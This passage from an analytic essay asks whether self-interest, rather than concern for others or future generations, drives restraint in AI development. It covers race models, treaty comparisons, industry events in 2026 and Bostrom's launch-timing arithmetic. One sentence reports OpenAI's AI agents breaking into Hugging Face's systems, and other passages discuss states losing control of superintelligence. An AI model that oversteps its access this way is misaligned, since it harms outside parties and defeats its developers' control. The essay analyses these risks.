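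Much of the disagreement is about statistics. In *Rejoinder to Weeden*, the economist Bryan Caplan says that the studies finding weak effects of self-interest control for other influences, including ideology. He would change his mind if Weeden and Kurzban added such controls to their analysis and found that ideology mattered little and that the effect of self-interest shrank by less than a quarter.

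Whether that is a fair test depends on where ideology comes from. If being poor makes people left-wing, and being left-wing makes them support benefits, then comparing poor and rich people who share an ideology would hide part of the effect of being poor. But if people get their ideology from their parents, and it happens to correlate with income, then leaving ideology out would overstate the effect of self-interest. Researchers cannot easily tell which is the case from surveys taken at a single moment.

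The dispute matters less for existential risk than for welfare benefits. Kurzban himself says in *Democracy May Be Less Deliberative Than You Think* (Penn Arts & Sciences Magazine) that self-interest may play no part in matters distant from everyday concerns, which for most people surely include the end of humanity.

This line of research is also limited because it detects self-interest by comparing people who have more to gain with people who have less. Human extinction would kill everyone, so there is no unaffected group to compare against. Even if every supporter of AI regulation were motivated only by fear of death, party and ideology could still explain all the differences between supporters and opponents in a standard survey. Age might offer a better test, because a twenty-year-old has more years to lose than an eighty-year-old, but young and old people also differ in many other ways.

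### What moves people to support precautions

Experiments avoid some of these problems. *Revisiting the self-interest versus values debate* (2010) describes one in which researchers told people about an invented proposal to raise tuition fees, either soon or further in the future. People's financial interests better predicted their opinions when the increase was near, but their opinions of a distant increase depended more on their values, in this case how much they objected to equality.

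This is only one experiment, and it involved money rather than survival. If the pattern holds for larger dangers, whether self-interest motivates people may depend on how soon they expect the harm. Someone who thinks AI could kill her within five years may respond to an appeal to her own safety, while someone who expects the danger around 2080 may respond better to an appeal to what she owes her grandchildren. This could also explain why MacAskill worried that people who joined out of fear would leave if the danger receded.

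People do at least seem receptive to appeals to the future, as the message tests by Rethink Priorities suggested. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which people tended to judge that creating happy people is good, which is close to many longtermists' view. They also note that environmentalism grew from a fringe movement to a major cause within about six decades, largely out of concern for future generations.

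The psychological research on climate change mentioned earlier links concern for future generations to more constructive ways of coping with the problem. But it is unclear which comes first. Concern may lead people to act, but people who join an environmental group for the company may also come to care about future generations through what they do there.

An appeal can also change what people say about extinction without making them put it ahead of other needs, as in the experiment by Coleman and colleagues. A better test would give people real money, tell some about the danger to themselves and others about the danger to people not yet born, and measure how much each group gave away. Judging by the arithmetic, a purely selfish person would keep all of it, however frightened.

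## Whether self-interest restrains rival companies and states

A government or a company that builds advanced AI can noticeably change the risk of a catastrophe, while one citizen's gift or vote hardly changes it. The leaders of these governments and companies would also die if everyone did. Whether fear for their own lives is enough to restrain them depends on how much they could gain from taking a risk and on what they expect their rivals to do.

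Suppose 10,000 employees own their company. Releasing a product early would earn them $50 billion but raise the risk of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. At $10 million per life, the extra risk would cost the employees and their families, 40,000 people in all, $400 million, which is less than a hundredth of the gain. It would cost the world's eight billion people $80 trillion, or 1,600 times the gain. The employees and their families bear only one part in 200,000 of the risk, whereas the selfish decision-maker in Jones's model bears all of it.

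Their own deaths count for more as the risk grows. If early release added ten percentage points to the risk, it would cost them $40 billion by the same calculation, and probably more, because the $10 million figure comes from small risks. Self-interest may stop a company from taking a risk it knows is large, but still allow a small one whose expected harm to everyone else far exceeds any benefit to them.

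### Care or haste

Suppose two developers are racing for a prize, such as money, fame or national power. Each can take care or rush. The risk of a disaster that kills everyone is 2% if both take care, 10% if one rushes and 12% if both do. If only one rushes, it wins. Otherwise each has an even chance of winning. The prize is worth nothing to either developer after a disaster.

Let the prize be worth 1 to each developer and survival be worth S, whether or not the developer wins. The table shows what each developer can expect.

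| What the developers do | Expected value to one of them | If S = 3 | If S = 10 | If S = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both take care | 0.98 × (S + ½) | 3.43 | 10.29 | 29.89 |
| It rushes, the other takes care | 0.90 × (S + 1) | 3.60 | 9.90 | 27.90 |
| It takes care, the other rushes | 0.90 × S | 2.70 | 9.00 | 27.00 |
| Both rush | 0.88 × (S + ½) | 3.08 | 9.24 | 26.84 |

If survival is worth three times the prize, each developer does better by rushing, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma: both rush and each gets a payoff of 3.08, although each would have got 3.43 if both had taken care. If survival is worth ten times the prize, each prefers to take care if the other does and to rush if the other rushes. If it is worth thirty times the prize, each takes care whatever the other does.

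The first change comes when S reaches about 5, where 0.98 × (S + ½) overtakes 0.90 × (S + 1). The second comes when S reaches 22, where 0.90 × S overtakes 0.88 × (S + ½). A developer at the lower threshold would accept up to about a one-in-six risk of death to be sure of a prize it would otherwise miss, while one at the upper threshold would accept at most about one in 23.

Between the thresholds, whether a developer should take care depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to do so. If it values survival at ten times the prize, it should take care when it thinks that chance is at least 38%. The minimum is 82% at six times the prize and about 3% at twenty times. Neither developer needs to care about anyone else to have this reason for caution.

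Building carefully still leaves a 2% risk of killing everyone. If both developers agreed to stop, each would be certain to survive but would give up its chance at the prize. Each would rather build carefully than stop, unless it valued survival at more than 24.5 times the prize. That risk amounts to 160 million deaths on average, and almost none of the people exposed to it have any chance of winning the prize.

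### Developers who underrate the danger

The thresholds depend on what the developers believe about the risk. In the next table, both developers underestimate the risk, and everything else stays the same.

| What both developers believe | Both rush if S is below | Each takes care regardless if S is above |
|---|---|---|
| The true risks (2%, 10%, 12%) | 5 | 22 |
| Half the true risks | 11 | 47 |
| A fifth of the true risks | 30 | 122 |

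A developer that values survival at 25 times the prize would always take care if it knew the true risks, but would always rush if it believed they were a fifth as large. Two developers that made this mistake could create a 12% chance of extinction while believing it was only 2.4%.

One developer that is optimistic about the risk may be enough to start a race. A realist that values survival ten times as much as winning will also rush, knowing the danger, if it expects its rival to. AI companies are likely to attract optimists, because people who think the danger is very great have reason not to found or join one. Better information about the risk could therefore do more to restrain self-interested developers than appeals to their conscience.

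### How much enmity matters

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed. Each team picks a safety level between 0 and 1, which is subtracted from its capability to give its score, and the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

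A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and 0 in a disaster, where e is its enmity towards that rival. In the terms of the earlier example, the prize is worth e and survival is worth 1 − e. At the maximum enmity of 1, a team has nothing to lose by taking risks, because it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

The table applies their formulas to a race in which capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a team could make up for any lack of capability by giving up all safety. It assumes that each team makes its best choice given what the others choose.

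| Survival compared with the prize | Two teams, capabilities unknown | Two teams, capabilities known | Five teams, capabilities unknown | Five teams, capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth nothing (e = 1) | 50% | 67% | 80% | 83% |
| Worth the same (e = ½) | 0% | 42% | 60% | 67% |
| Worth 5 times as much (e = ⅙) | 0% | 16% | 0% | 33% |

In this model, the chance of disaster falls as teams care more about survival and less about winning, and rises with the number of competitors. Surprisingly, it also rises when teams know one another's capabilities. A team that sees a rival close behind gives up just enough safety to stay ahead, while a team without that knowledge has to weigh a certain loss of safety against an uncertain gain in speed. Even when survival is worth five times as much as winning, five well-informed teams have a one-in-three chance of disaster.

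The model shows that ordinary rivalry can be deadly even when no one is reckless about their own life. Its percentages are not forecasts, because it assumes that full safety removes all risk, which may be impossible in reality, and that every team understands the danger perfectly.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply similar reasoning to two states that can each race or pause. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. They based the 15% partly on surveys of AI researchers, but acknowledge that such figures are very uncertain. In their model, a state that pauses can still win, but is less likely to.

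Their formulas produce the same three possibilities as in the case of the two developers. If the states are evenly matched and the loser gets nothing, both race when a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. When it is more than 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. Between these values, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause. The thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9 when the loser gets 30% of the winner's benefits, so sharing the gains from AI would make restraint easier.

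An unequal race adds the danger that fear of catastrophe will restrain the leading state, which has the most to lose, and leave its rival free to overtake it. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. It will pause, even if its rival races, once a catastrophe is 1.4 times as bad as winning is good. The trailing state will keep racing until that ratio reaches 3.6, even if the leader pauses, because racing is its best chance of catching up.

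Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful. They cite open letters from researchers, polls, and the safety institutes that several governments set up from 2023 onwards. This is evidence of growing concern, but a government can fund an institute to study a danger while racing as fast as before. They also treat each state as one rational actor, although they acknowledge that a president facing re-election may prefer a quick success to the nation's long-term safety.

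### A race that defeats its own purpose

People who want the United States to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) usually argue that the first state to build it would dominate all the others. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this for the sake of argument and claim that it counts against racing. They assume that states care most about their own survival.

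A democracy that raced to build superintelligence to protect itself could lose a war, lose control of the system or stop being a democracy. If superintelligence could neutralise a rival's nuclear weapons, the rival would have reason to attack the data centres before it was finished. If it could defeat the armies of great powers, losing control of it would be fatal to the state that built it. If it stayed under control, the few people who commanded it would have the means to overthrow their own government.

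Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a matter of trust, not a prisoner's dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table reverses the 2 and the 0, which doesn't fit this argument.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. Even imperfect inspections could give it that much confidence.

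The conclusion follows only if winning alone is much worse for a state than mutual restraint, and another of their examples shows how this can fail. Suppose the United States believes that it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese domination. A state that regards both outcomes as total defeat will build superintelligence, because a 10% chance of defeat is better than a 20% chance.

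The state is calculating correctly, given that it cares only about its own survival, like the patriot described earlier. If China were also 10% likely to lose control of what it built, the risk of extinction would be 2% with American restraint and 10% without it. Someone who cared about everyone alive would therefore prefer restraint, unless she thought Chinese domination was more than about 44% as bad as extinction. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5% would make restraint better for both the state's survival and humanity's.

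Such an agreement needs inspectors, and states dislike letting rivals see their military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think an agreement to control superintelligence could avoid most of this difficulty because a project would need huge data centres that satellites can see. They admit that monitoring would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or use much less computing power. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues raises another problem with inspection. It helps a state to know that its rival is taking care, but knowing that the rival is close behind may do harm, and an inspector is likely to learn both.

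Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two states can disagree widely about who is ahead. They also argue that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, although many American politicians and executives talk as if it were. If they are right, an American race could provoke China into racing too. They also cite doubts that the winner would dominate. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and others expect spies to erase any lead. If winning would bring less advantage than the racers suppose, self-interest favours more caution than they show.

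### Rivals who mean well

Replacing selfish developers with altruists would not necessarily end the race. If both developers cared equally about everyone and agreed about what to do with the technology, it would not matter to them who won, so both would take care. But if each thinks humanity would be worse off if the other won, the prize is the good that it believes its own victory would do, and the earlier arithmetic still applies. An altruist who thinks its rival would waste a fifth of the value of humanity's future will rush whatever the rival does. It will take care whatever the rival does only if it thinks the rival would waste less than about 4% of that value.

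Two of the leading AI companies began with such aims. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a non-profit to benefit humanity, and a group of its researchers later left to found Anthropic, with more emphasis on safety. Both companies have since competed to build the most capable systems. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has also called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which suggests he thinks it matters a great deal who wins.

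In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom credits Amodei with speaking openly about the risks, but thinks glory and ambition probably drive him more than money does. Haggstrom bases this largely on the tone of an essay in which, as he reads it, Amodei casts himself as a hero leading humanity through danger. This is thin evidence of Amodei's motives. A sincere altruist, an ambitious man and a businessman could all found a safety-minded company and then race its rivals, and each could believe he was the altruist.

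Well-meaning people can also do harm simply because there are several of them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can launch a project that affects everyone. All of them want only the common good, and each launches the project if he judges that it would do more good than harm. Their judgements are right on average but contain random errors. If the project is harmful, it still goes ahead if even one member mistakenly approves of it.

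In their example, the project's harm is as large as the typical error in judging its value. A person deciding alone would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person does so rises to about 50% in a group of four and 82% in a group of ten. These mistakes come from errors of judgment rather than selfishness, so more concern for others would not help. It would help if each member allowed for the fact that his opinion matters only when he is the most optimistic person in the group. In another of their examples, a member of a group of four should act only if the project looks better than neutral by a full typical error.

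The physicist Joseph Rotblat acted from good motives throughout his involvement with the atomic bomb. In 1939 he realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and he kept quiet because he thought the discovery threatened mankind. When war broke out, he feared that the Germans were working on a bomb, so he told colleagues and thereby helped to start the British atomic project. He later left the American project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

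Unlike the people in the model, AI companies are likely to make some of the same mistakes, because they read the same research and hire from the same universities. Shared errors make it less likely that one company alone will be too optimistic, but more likely that all of them will be wrong together. The curse also applies to projects that need everyone to take part, because a single member can block them. For example, a pause that requires every leading company fails if one of them sincerely believes that pausing is more dangerous than continuing.

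### Montreal and Kyoto

Environmental treaties give some evidence of how states respond to a shared danger. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from skin cancer. Emissions of these chemicals fell by more than 95%. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 was meant to cut greenhouse gas emissions, but the United States never ratified it, and many countries that did missed their targets or had easy ones.

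Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, attributes the difference mainly to what each agreement offered the United States. For Montreal, he uses the US Environmental Protection Agency's figures from the time, in 1985 dollars. For Kyoto, he relies on an influential study by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

| | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|
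| Montreal, if other countries join | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |
| The same cuts by the United States alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion |
| Kyoto | Much less than the cost | $325 billion |

The benefits of the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that deplete the ozone layer, were about 170 times its cost. Even acting alone, the United States would have gained 65 times what it spent. It was in the position of a developer that takes care whatever its rival does, and it had already banned most aerosol sprays containing these chemicals in 1978. The Kyoto Protocol, which limits greenhouse gas emissions, was a bad bargain for the United States even if every country complied. For the United States, this was worse than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side at least gains when both cooperate.

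Other countries needed more persuasion. Britain resisted controls on ozone-destroying chemicals, partly to protect the manufacturer Imperial Chemical Industries, which changed its mind when it saw it could sell substitutes. Poorer countries received extra time and a fund that began at $400 million. Countries that broke the rules faced trade sanctions, which Kyoto did not have. One powerful country's strong national interest was therefore enough to start the agreement, but completing it required rules and payments.

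"National interest" is also broader than self-interest. The American estimate included more than five million deaths from skin cancer by 2165, and many of the victims would not be born for a century. Sunstein notes that officials gave these later deaths fairly heavy weight, which suggests some altruism towards future generations, though only of Americans. The Montreal Protocol is therefore better evidence that states act out of concern for their own people than that individuals act out of fear for themselves.

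When a shorter version of the cost-benefit explanation appeared in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2008), Daniel Magraw responded that it plays down the differences between ozone depletion and climate change, and that other considerations may move governments. Sunstein accepts that moral commitments can matter. He also mentions that skin cancer was easy to picture and that giving up spray cans was no great hardship.

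If extinction threatened within twenty years, every living American would have a great deal to gain from preventing it, as they did from preventing ozone loss. Vaccines and safer laboratories also resemble ozone protection in their costs, because one country can pay for them without helping a rival. Slowing the race to build AI is different. Companies found cheap substitutes for the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, but nothing can replace the advantage of being first to build AI, and whatever one side gives up may go to the other. A government can therefore have an enormous interest in all sides slowing down together but no interest in slowing down alone.

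### What rivals did in 2026

Events in 2026 provide a rough test of this, although the motives behind them are hard to separate. Both developers in the earlier example would welcome a rule that made them both take care, including the one that would rush without it. Calls for joint restraint are therefore weak evidence of how a company would act on its own. It is stronger evidence when a company gives something up while its rivals carry on.

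In February 2026, Anthropic weakened a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This fits the unequal race, in which only the leader can stop without falling behind. The change is good evidence that competition affects even a company founded for the sake of safety, but no evidence of why, because a company that wants profits and one that fears what a careless rival would do with the technology would both have reason to make it.

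In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. They said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Signing required little of them, and they could have done it out of fear for themselves, their children or all of humanity. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, another AI company, said he hoped the statement would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed, a reason consistent with a lack of trust.

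OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its AI agents broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It announced a wider pause in September, after further incidents. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer. These pauses show that companies will sometimes pause some training without waiting for their rivals. But a company whose product attacks other people's computers has ordinary commercial reasons to stop and repair it, such as the risk of lawsuits, regulatory action and lost customers. Those reasons could explain the pauses without fear of extinction, though it may have played a part.

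On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to pace its progress. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match this. Such quick agreement is consistent with each company having waited for assurance about the others, but also with the companies wanting to look responsible without giving up much. The full title of ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) adds that putting the agreement into practice is harder.

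The best candidate for a sacrifice is a delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei wrote in a second essay that the company would delay the first main stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would extend the delay if its safeguards were not good enough by then. Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and related work. The summer pauses could be explained as repairs after accidents, but Amodei said that no incident had caused this one.

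Even so, the delay may have done Anthropic little harm. Smaller research projects continued, which would recover some of the lost time, and a company more than six weeks ahead of its rivals could expect to keep its lead. A longer Chinese version of the same article, UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, reports that Anthropic's share price rose by 16% that day. The rise suggests that investors did not consider the delay a serious loss, but it does not prove that they liked it, because the shares had also joined a major stock index and a broker had recommended them that day.

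UA.News also reports several explanations based on self-interest. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic in 2025 of stirring up fear so that regulation would protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubted this, because companies usually capture regulators quietly and over many years, while the argument about AI is public and most people are wary of the industry. Reed Albergotti of the news site Semafor argued that a slowdown would suit the companies financially, because each new model costs far more than the last. Jensen Huang opposed a slowdown. He runs Nvidia, which sells AI chips and would lose orders, much as Imperial Chemical Industries expected to lose from controls on its chemicals.

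In the same essay, Amodei called for a law because he thought nothing else would ensure that everyone complied. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how far AI may surpass people, which developers could raise as safety methods improved. They did not say what should happen to a company that exceeded it. Competitors who privately agree to slow down may also be breaking the law against cartels, so even companies that trusted one another might need a government's permission. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal.

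The US government has preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in early December they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and adopt minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. None of these steps requires a company to give up a lead. Companies could accept them out of self-interest, to avoid stricter laws, or out of public spirit, as a start. The audits may still be useful, because a developer between the two thresholds lacks evidence that its rivals are taking care.

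Talks between governments are at an even earlier stage. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the United States and China had agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. Both have an interest in not mistaking an accident for an attack, whether or not either would slow AI development. President Trump said the same week that the United States would not slow down. The talks are evidence that each government fears being surprised by the other, but there is no sign yet that either would give up an advantage to make everyone safer.

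## Which kind of concern favours caution over speed

Even if rival companies and states trusted one another, they would still have to decide how long to wait before launching superintelligence. Waiting gives researchers time to make it safer, but people whom a successful launch might have saved will die in the meantime. Bostrom argues that anyone who cares only about people alive now should usually accept a short wait and a considerable risk. If he is right, self-interest supports spending money on safety but not a long delay, which people would want only if they also cared about what happens after their deaths.

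### Surgery for a fatal condition

Some critics compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom rejects the comparison because a person who refuses to play roulette stays safe, while people who refuse to build superintelligence will die anyway. About 170,000 people die every day. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who can expect to live a few more months without an operation. The operation might kill her at once or give her many healthy years.

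His simplest calculation assumes that people alive now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence did what its makers intended, it might cure diseases and reverse ageing, so that everyone had the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. That rate is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1/0.0007, or 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that a launch kills everyone immediately. Launching then raises life expectancy if:

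(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true when x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. It would rise to 67% if all 60 years were twice as good as life is now.

The 97% comes from comparing a launch today with no launch ever, and from valuing the last of the 1,400 years as highly as the next one, so it is not a recommendation. If every year counts equally, a coin toss between immediate death and twice as many remaining years is a fair bet. Bostrom thinks few people would take that bet, and his later calculations account for this.

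### Longer lives and larger incomes

People might also accept a risk to become rich. Jones (2023) found in *The A.I. Dilemma* that longer lives justify far more risk than higher incomes do.

He estimates that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, or six times what she consumes in a year. The value of extra income then depends on how quickly its benefit shrinks as people get richer. In his middle case, a year of life has a value of 6 at today's average income and can never exceed 7, so even infinite wealth would improve each year by only a sixth. If incomes would stay the same without AI, infinite wealth would justify at most a one-in-seven risk of extinction. Because incomes would grow even without AI, the limit falls to about 7%.

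Extra years of life do not lose their value in this way. Jones supposes that AI halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the highest one-time risk of extinction worth taking for each reward.

| How quickly extra income loses its value | Incomes grow by 10% a year | Infinite income | 10% growth and lives twice as long | Infinite income and lives twice as long |
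|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| Faster (middle case) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| Faster still | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

Giving the future more weight can either lower or raise the limit on acceptable risk, depending on how AI affects how long people live. In the middle case with infinite income, the extra weight lowers the limit from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI has no effect on life expectancy. If AI doubles life expectancy, the extra weight raises the limit from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too.

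This surprising result holds only if the choice is between using AI now and never using it. Jones describes a world that will last 10,000 years, with a million births a year. Halving the death rate would double its population from 100 million to 200 million, which would justify a risk of extinction of nearly one half. But if people could wait a century for much safer AI, they would lose only about 1% of that benefit. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk is lower. Someone who cares about future generations can therefore want them to have longer lives and still oppose an early launch.

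### How long should the living wait?

Suppose the risk of a fatal launch is now 50% and safety research lowers it at a continuous rate of 10% a year. Suppose also that everyone alive has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, and so an average of 40 years left to live. This simplified calculation assumes that success is so valuable that people care only about living to enjoy it.

Let p be the current risk of a fatal launch, r the rate at which research lowers it and m the yearly loss from waiting. Another year of research adds r × p to the chance of success. But a fraction m of people will die during that year, and each of them loses a chance of 1 − p. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as:

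r × p > m × (1 − p)

The best time to launch is when the risk, p, has fallen to m/(m + r). At the start, waiting another year adds 5 percentage points to a person's chance of benefiting and takes away 1.25. After about nine years, the risk has fallen to 20%, and the gain and loss from waiting another year are both 2 points. Bostrom's own formula also counts the years people live before the launch and the deaths that still occur after it, but it gives nearly the same answer, a risk of 19% after nine and a half years.

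If the starting risk is 50%, people alive today should wait at most about nine years, whatever the pace of research. If the risk halved every year, they should wait only about four years, because little risk would remain by then. If it fell by 1% a year, they should launch at once, because more people would die during the wait than the extra safety would save. Bostrom finds that long waits are best only if the initial risk is very high and research is neither fast nor extremely slow.

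The next table applies his formulas to the same case with other assumptions about what people value.

| Assumptions | Risk at launch | Years of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 19% | 9.5 |
| People discount the future by 3% a year | 16% | 11.6 |
| The same, and life after success is twice as good | 26% | 6.7 |
| The same, but ten times as good | 34% | 4.0 |
| Twice as good, but extra years matter less to people who already have many | 21% | 8.5 |

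Discounting the future lengthens the wait before launch if the only reward is a longer life, since most of the extra centuries are far away. It can shorten the wait if life would become much better right after launch, because impatient people want those benefits soon. But with a 3% discount rate, even an infinitely better life would not justify launching while the risk was above about 35%.

Bostrom also expects the pace of safety research to vary. Until developers have a system ready to launch, researchers can study only weaker ones. Once they have that system, they may learn a great deal within weeks or months and make good progress for another year or so, before the remaining problems become harder. If research lowered the risk at a rate of 100% a year, the living should keep waiting until the risk reached about 2%. If the rate then dropped to 5%, they should launch at any risk below 33%.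 So the best pause may be short, ending when the rapid progress does. Bostrom's advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop the technology quickly, then pause briefly before using it fully.

Tests could help decide when to end the pause. In one of his models, a system fails each safety test with a probability equal to its risk of causing a catastrophe. If researchers think a system is equally likely to have a risk of 5% or 80%, three passes lower the chance that its risk is 80% from 50% to below 1%. But if the two possibilities were 10% and 20%, three passes would lower the chance that its risk is 20% only from 50% to 41%. Researchers could therefore use such tests to identify a terrible system, but not to show that a fairly safe one is safe enough.

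Bostrom warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good. Work might move to less careful developers or to the military. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advanced in a dangerous leap when the pause ended. A temporary pause could also become permanent, since the officials in charge would mostly be healthy people who were in no hurry. He is more favourable to a leading company spending some of its lead on safety, because that kind of pause ends when a competitor catches up, but he thinks any lead today is only a few months.

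### How long should humanity wait?

Someone who cares only about humanity's survival loses much less by waiting. Ordinary deaths do not end humanity, because new people are born. Her only risk in waiting is that some other catastrophe ends humanity before AI is safe enough to launch. If that risk is 0.1% a year, m/(m + r) is about 1%, and she should wait about 39 years.

Bostrom describes a 2021 model by Binder that compares the same two dangers, the background risk while humanity waits and the one-time risk of the launch. In that model, humanity should launch when another year of research would raise the chance of success by the same proportion as the yearly background risk. The simplified calculation meets this condition. At a 1% risk of failure, the chance of success is 99% and rising by about 0.1% a year, equal to the yearly background risk.

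| Years of waiting | Risk at launch | Chance that someone alive now lives to benefit | Chance that humanity survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 20% | 64% | 79% |
| 20 | 7% | 57% | 91% |
| 39 | 1% | 37% | 95% |

For the first nine years, waiting is better for both the living and humanity, so even a purely selfish person should oppose an immediate launch. After that, their interests conflict. Waiting 20 years instead of nine lowers a living person's chance of survival by 7 percentage points and raises humanity's by 12. Someone who gave the two chances equal weight would wait between 16 and 17 years and launch at a risk of just under 10%. She would not have to be impartial, because she might love humanity in the way Scheffler describes and also want to live for centuries herself.

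The conflict also means that safety research does less for humanity if selfish people decide when to launch. Suppose the risk is 30%, and people who care only about the living would wait four years and launch at 20%. If a discovery halves the initial risk to 15%, they will launch at once. The risk at launch falls only from 20% to 15%, because they use much of the improvement to launch sooner.

The two answers would be closer in a more dangerous world. If the background risk of extinction were 2.5% a year instead of 0.1%, someone who cared only about humanity should also launch after nine years. Bostrom thinks that the period just before superintelligence could be unusually dangerous, because weaker AI might help people make biological weapons or might provoke a major war.

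But Bostrom's figure for ordinary deaths, 2.5% of people a year, makes the conflict look bigger than it is. That rate would mean 200 million deaths a year. If 170,000 people die every day, the annual total is 62 million, or about 0.8% of everyone alive. The 2.5% rate gives the right average remaining life, but it puts too many of the deaths in the next few years. Most people alive today are still young and will probably not die for decades. With a rate of 0.8%, the living should wait about 19 years and launch at a risk of 7%. The best wait would be slightly shorter, because their death rate will rise as they age, but still much longer than nine years.

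### The old and the young

Self-interest can favour very different launch dates for people of different ages. In a rich country, roughly 5% of eighty-year-olds die each year, so by the same rule, an eighty-year-old who cared only about herself should want a launch in four years, at a risk of 33%. The forty-year-old woman with two small children has a small chance of dying before she is sixty. At typical death rates, it is in her own interest to wait about 20 years, until the risk is about 7%. It is in her five-year-old's interest to wait about 35 years, until the risk is below 2%.

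That is nearly as long as someone who cared only about humanity's survival would wait. So a mother who puts her children first can want almost as much caution as a longtermist, even if she has no concern for strangers or the unborn. Bostrom answers that people love their parents and grandparents as well as their children. An old man may want a later launch for the sake of his grandchildren, and a young woman may want an earlier one for the sake of her father. Bostrom thinks these effects roughly cancel out across society, but they need not do so for each person. A woman with two small children and no living parents still has good reason to wait.

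Impartial concern for everyone alive can favour less caution. It gives a healthy young person a reason to accept more risk than she would choose for herself, because many of the people she cares about are too old or ill to wait. Bostrom adds that giving priority to the worst off would usually bring the launch forward further, because people who are sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain. People in poor countries are younger on average, but they have fewer years left than people in rich countries.

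He also considers the view that a life is complete at about seventy and that further years add little. That view favours a much longer wait, because a failed launch could deprive the young of a normal life, while the old would gain little from success. Bostrom rejects this view because old age would no longer bring illness and loneliness. Even now, many old people value their remaining time highly. When researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of their next year they would trade for excellent health, over two-thirds would part with no more than a month.

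### What the surgery comparison leaves out

Haggstrom objects that most people do not value their lives in this way. If you asked an average person what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 she would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, he thinks she would find the question bizarre and would not answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He offers no survey to support this, but he is surely right that people want more than additional years. Many also want humanity to continue after them. Haggstrom himself cares about future generations, which the calculation leaves out.

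Bostrom accepts that people may have such wishes, and says his analysis does not by itself support any policy. In a note to an online version, he adds that judging the best time to launch would require considering other important factors. Haggstrom thinks these caveats let Bostrom avoid responsibility for a reckless conclusion, and fears what policymakers might do with it. Working out what follows from caring only about the living is reasonable, since many people give the distant future little weight. But the surgery comparison is apt only for someone who does not mind what happens after the patient's death.

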